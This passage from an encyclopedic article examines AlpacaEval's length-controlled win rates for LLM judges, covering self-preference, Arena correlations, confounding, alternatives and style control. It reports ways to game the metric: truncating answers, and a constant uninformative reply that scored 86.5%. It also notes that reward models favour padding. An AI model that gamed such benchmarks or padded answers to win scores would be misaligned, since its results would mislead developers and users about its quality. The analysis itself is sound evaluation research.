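The displacements come from the same formula as before. The regression beats the length-balanced method on every measure, but its lead over length normalization is less certain. That lead in correlation is only half as large as the regression's lead over the raw win rate, and even the larger lead missed the usual threshold for significance. Dubois and colleagues say the simple normalized score performs "surprisingly well". They chose the regression partly because it estimates a direct effect and still behaves like a win rate.

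### Cheating with truncated answers

The last column of the table comes from an attack that Dubois and colleagues designed against their own method. They took GPT-4's answers and kept the ones that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. They cut the rest to a few characters.

The judge rated the truncated answers poorly, and the raw win rate was only 3.7%. But in the regression's data, the model lost whenever its answers were very short and won whenever they were about as long as the baseline's. Without the penalty on φ, the length coefficient, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted an LC win rate of 25.9%. With the penalty, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's weakness first, the prediction fell to 12.2%. Dubois and colleagues say the penalty had no perceptible effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated.

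The LC score of 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score, so the penalty limits the attack but doesn't stop it. Length normalization does better, at 7.3%, because it only scales up a very low win rate. The length-balanced score reaches 44.5%, presumably because its group of longer answers contains only a few excellent ones that were not shortened, and these count for half of the result.

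The attack would not have helped GPT-4 in practice. The GPT-4 versions in the leaderboard's top 15 all have LC win rates of at least 30.2% with their ordinary answers, which is higher than the truncated answers scored even without the penalty. To gain, a cheater would need a less destructive edit, such as shortening only the answers that would have lost anyway. The paper tests only this attack, on one model's answers, so it does not establish how much a more careful attack could gain.

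### Three different judges

Length is not the only bias a judge can have. GPT-4 Turbo might also favour answers that resemble its own, and the regression does nothing about that. Dubois and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge some of the same models. Each row below shows the scores that one judge gave:

| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
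|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges produce the same ranking. Claude 3 Opus ranks GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large ranks both of the others above itself. The scores still show some self-preference. Mistral Large scores every model below the baseline higher than GPT-4 Turbo does, and the gap is largest for Mistral Large itself, at 12.8 points. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

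Five models are too few to show much more than that, especially when they differ as widely as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between closely matched models, a bias of several points could easily decide the order, and correcting for length would probably not remove it. In *Play Favorites* (2025), controlling for length barely changed the estimated self-preference of GPT and Claude judges.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran a larger check with newer systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged ten models on all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, using raw win rates. Any two judges ordered only about one to three of the 45 pairs of models differently. But two to four of the nine adjacent pairs in each judge's ranking were too close to separate statistically, mainly because 805 instructions are a limited sample.

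Judges that agree on raw win rates can also disagree once answer length is controlled for. All three judges ranked Alibaba's Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. When Ayyagari recalculated the scores using only the instructions on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 4.5 higher.

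## Later tests, criticisms and uses, mid-2024 to 2026

### Lower correlations with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues measured the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena themselves. Three other groups measured the correlation in 2024 on different models, and all got lower figures. Each group was introducing its own benchmark, which did better than AlpacaEval in the comparison.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, presented Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests filtered from 200,000 that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. They compared the 20 highest-placed Arena models that were also on the AlpacaEval leaderboard on 13 April 2024. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, had models debate each other before a committee of other models. They chose nine models from the Arena's top 30 to represent the popular model families.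 Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, wrote a test set that includes law, medicine and several languages, and used it to rank ten strong models.

| Test | Models | Arena ranking | Correlation of LC win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chiang and colleagues | 20 | English, 13 April 2024 | 0.919 |
| Li, Chiang and colleagues | the same 20 | English Hard Prompts, corrected for style | 0.881 |
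| Zhao and colleagues | 9 | English, April 2024 or later | 0.821 |
| Raju and colleagues | 10 | 25 July 2024, no category named | 0.297 |

The Spearman correlation can be lower without larger errors, because the same difference in ranks reduces it more when there are fewer models. If a model's two ranks typically differ by 2.2 places, the correlation is 0.98 for 38 models, 0.93 for 20 and only 0.71 for ten. The first result in the table corresponds to a typical difference of 2.3 places, about the same as in the original test. The correlation also falls when the models are closely matched, as they are in a test of only the best ones. A judge and a crowd of voters can easily disagree about two models of almost equal strength, but they will nearly always agree that GPT-4 Turbo beats Alpaca 7B.

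The fall from 0.919 to 0.881 is also hard to interpret because the second ranking, unlike the first, uses only votes on difficult requests and corrects them for length and formatting. AlpacaEval consists mostly of general chat requests, so some of the fall may come from the switch to difficult requests.

AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.8214 in *Auto-Arena* probably doesn't cover all nine models. Without ties, no ranking of nine models can produce that value, but a ranking of seven can if the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 10. Arena-Hard's 0.8571 in the same comparison fits seven models with a Σd² of 8. Swapping two neighbouring models can change Σd² by 2, so Arena-Hard's lead over AlpacaEval could result from the order of a single pair.

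The correlation of 0.297 is harder to believe. Raju and colleagues also score each benchmark on all 45 pairs of models. A benchmark gains a point when it and the Arena both confidently rank a pair in the same order, loses a point when they confidently disagree, and scores zero when either cannot separate the two models. The Arena separated every pair. LC win rates separated 33 and scored 29 points, so they must have agreed with the Arena on 31 pairs and disagreed on two. A correlation of 0.297 is only just possible with so few pairs out of order. It would require some models to be ranked very far from their Arena positions, which is unlikely with only two confident errors.

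The same paper reports a correlation of 0.0787 for each of three other judges, and attributes this to three pairs of models in the wrong order. Swapping three pairs of adjacent models in the ranking would still leave the correlation at 0.96. A calculation error seems the most likely explanation, so the 0.297 should carry little weight. AlpacaEval still ranks last of the three benchmarks on the pairwise measure, with 64.4% of the possible points, against 75.5% for Arena-Hard and 84.4% for the paper's own test set.

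Li, Chiang and colleagues argue that rank correlation is too coarse a measure. MT-bench correlates slightly better with the style-corrected Arena ranking than LC AlpacaEval does (0.907 against 0.881), but it can confidently separate only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval. A developer choosing between two similar models would learn far more from AlpacaEval.

### Models that always write more than the baseline

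The regression requires some of each model's answers to be longer than the baseline's and some to be shorter or about as long. This is an example of positivity, the statistical requirement that every group studied include both treated and untreated cases so that researchers can estimate the treatment's effect.

The regression has trouble separating a model's quality, θ, from the effect of length, φ, when the model's answers are almost always much longer than the baseline's. In an invented example, they are 1,900 characters longer on average, with a standard deviation of 600. For most instructions tanh(d / s) then lies between 0.97 and 1, so the length term is nearly constant and the data determine only the sum of θ and φ. If the model wins 60% of the time, that sum is about 0.4. A φ of 0.1 gives an LC win rate of 58%, and a φ of 0.9 gives 38%. Both fit the judge's preferences almost equally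 well, so the choice between them depends largely on the penalties that keep the coefficients small.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* reports that training Llama 3 8B to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers made its own answers 1,883 characters longer on average. The trained model's LC win rate looked disproportionately high next to its results on MixEval-Hard, a test of questions with known answers. The paper says only that a failure of positivity may be the reason. The gap could also arise because the two benchmarks measure different things, or because a GPT-4 Turbo judge may favor a model that imitates GPT-4 Turbo for reasons other than length.

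One suggestion is to prompt a model for shorter or longer answers when its ordinary ones are too uniform in length. This would supply the missing lengths, but asking for a brief answer also changes what the model says.

### When something makes an answer both longer and better

The regression can still give the wrong correction for a model whose answers vary widely in length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* gives the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and can also make it better. Writing out the steps is then a confounder, a common cause of both length and quality. Longer answers win more often, φ rises, and setting the length difference to zero removes part of a real advantage. The regression's instruction term helps a little, but it describes how hard an instruction is for the baseline, not whether a particular model wrote out the steps.

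In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, the correction seems to have removed credit for better content along with the credit for length. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. People preferred the new answers 66.7% of the time, and the raw win rate was 70.2%, but the LC win rate was 49.4%, which means no improvement. People still preferred the new answers 58.9% of the time when the reference answers were of similar length.

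### Comparing answers of similar length

Those reference answers are part of AdapAlpaca, the alternative that Hu and colleagues propose in the same study, published in the EMNLP proceedings in November 2025. They split quality into desirability and information mass, and information mass grows with length. To remove the advantage of length, they compare answers that are about equally long.

The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer every AlpacaEval instruction five times, once in each of these length bands: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each answer from the evaluated model with GPT-4 Turbo's answer in the same band. The score is an ordinary win rate, with no regression. The researchers also asked people to vote on the matched pairs. In the table below, "Enhanced" refers to the prompt for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

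| Model and prompt | LC win rate | People, similar lengths | Judge, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 25.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 38.6% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 42.6% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
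| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 31.0% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 38.5% | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 40.6% | 43.2% | 44.0% |

The judge and the human voters differ by about one point on average when the answers have similar lengths, compared with 3.9 points on the standard AlpacaEval pairs. This is good evidence that length causes much of their disagreement.

Hu and colleagues compared LC win rates with human votes on pairs of unequal length and found an average gap of 13.6 points. Using human votes on pairs of matched length is fairer and reduces the gap to 8.3 points, so the result is weaker evidence against the regression than the first figure suggests. Most of the remaining gap comes from the concise answers of Llama and Qwen. Even for those answers, the two methods estimate different things. AdapAlpaca compares a short answer with another short answer, while the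 LC win rate predicts how the model would do if it wrote as much as the baseline.

AdapAlpaca matches short answers only loosely by length, since an answer of 20 words and one of 190 fall in the same band. Models that write different amounts are also compared with different reference answers, which may not be equally good. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that holding an answer to a fixed length might alter its quality. The method also needs new judge calls for every model, whereas the regression can reuse stored preferences.

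### Weaknesses that have little to do with length

Setting the length difference to zero helps only if the judge's remaining preferences follow quality. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported that giving the same uninformative reply to every prompt achieved a raw win rate of 76.9% and a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The correction raised the score because the reply was short.

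In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. They concluded that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. Part of the mismatch is to be expected, since writing a good cover letter, for example, requires little of what a knowledge test measures. But a higher LC win rate is not good evidence that a model has become more accurate or safer.

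### The same correction for human votes

In August 2024 LMSYS applied a similar regression to Chatbot Arena's human votes and credited AlpacaEval's method as a precedent. It added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + Σ c_k × z_k )

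where β is a model's strength, z_k is the difference between the two answers on feature k, and c_k is the weight of that feature. Before normalization, each difference is

(value for A − value for B) / (value for A + value for B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term is the same for both pairs, because each differs by 20 tokens.

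The Arena also uses the same weights for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each one. Shared weights are estimated from every model's answers, so a single model that always writes long answers is less of a problem. However, the regression cannot represent extra length helping some models more than others.

The fitted weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If a normalized difference of 1 means one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

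Length had by far the largest weight, but formatting mattered more for some models. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while correcting for formatting alone moved it up eight. Length and formatting overlap, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and headers. AlpacaEval's regression has no term for formatting, so a model could still gain from formatting on that benchmark.

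These results make it harder to use uncorrected votes as a standard. If voters favour long answers, a judge that also favours them will match the votes more closely than one unaffected by length, so a perfect correction would lower the correlation. A fairer test corrects both the votes and the judge's preferences, as Li, Chiang and colleagues did for Arena-Hard with the same four features. Its correlation with the style-corrected Arena ranking was 0.949 before they corrected the judge's preferences and 0.986 afterwards. For 20 models, that reduces the typical difference in rank from 1.8 places to 1.0.

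They also repeated the experiment of asking a model for more detail. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 without the correction, but fell from 41.7 to 39.8 with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about four points with the correction. These drops suggest that a shared weight can overcorrect, though they also mean that a developer would gain nothing from padding answers in these cases.

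The site, now called Arena, later added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to its style correction, using a language model to classify tone on a five-point scale. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records in August 2025 that the ranking of search tools would go back to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently there. This implies that other rankings were already using the style correction by default.

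In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a regression term for each bias. The style-corrected text ranking was still in use around that time. A user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the ranking's public dataset lacked a recent Gemini model, and Arena's staff added the missing data.

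### Correcting reward models

Reward models score answers during training and, like the judges, favor longer ones. Hu and colleagues gave ten of them GPT-4 Turbo's concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. A model trained to maximize these scores can learn to write longer answers whether or not the added text is useful.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects a reward model's scores for length after the model has produced them. The method uses answers of similar length to estimate how much of a score length alone would predict, then subtracts that amount. Like LC win rates, it works without retraining the scorer. It raised accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Both methods remove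 some deserved credit when longer answers really are better.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would withdraw gpt-4-1106-preview, the default judge and baseline of AlpacaEval 2.0, in March 2026. The baseline's answers are stored, and anyone can recalculate old LC win rates from the stored preferences. Scoring new models requires another judge, though, and the results are not directly comparable with old scores because LC win rates vary by judge. The stored γ values, which describe how hard each instruction is for the baseline, also come from the old judge's preferences and may not suit a new judge.

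Researchers still use LC win rates to compare training methods, as *SP^2DPO* did in 2026. This use is demanding because versions of one model are often close in strength and training may change how much they write, so small differences between models and the positivity problem both matter. Reporting the average answer length of each version beside its score would at least show readers where the estimate is likely to be unreliable.

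Length still matters with newer judges. In Ayyagari's 2026 tests, controlling for length reversed the ranking of two strong models under two of the three judges, although this check does not measure how strong the judges' length bias is.
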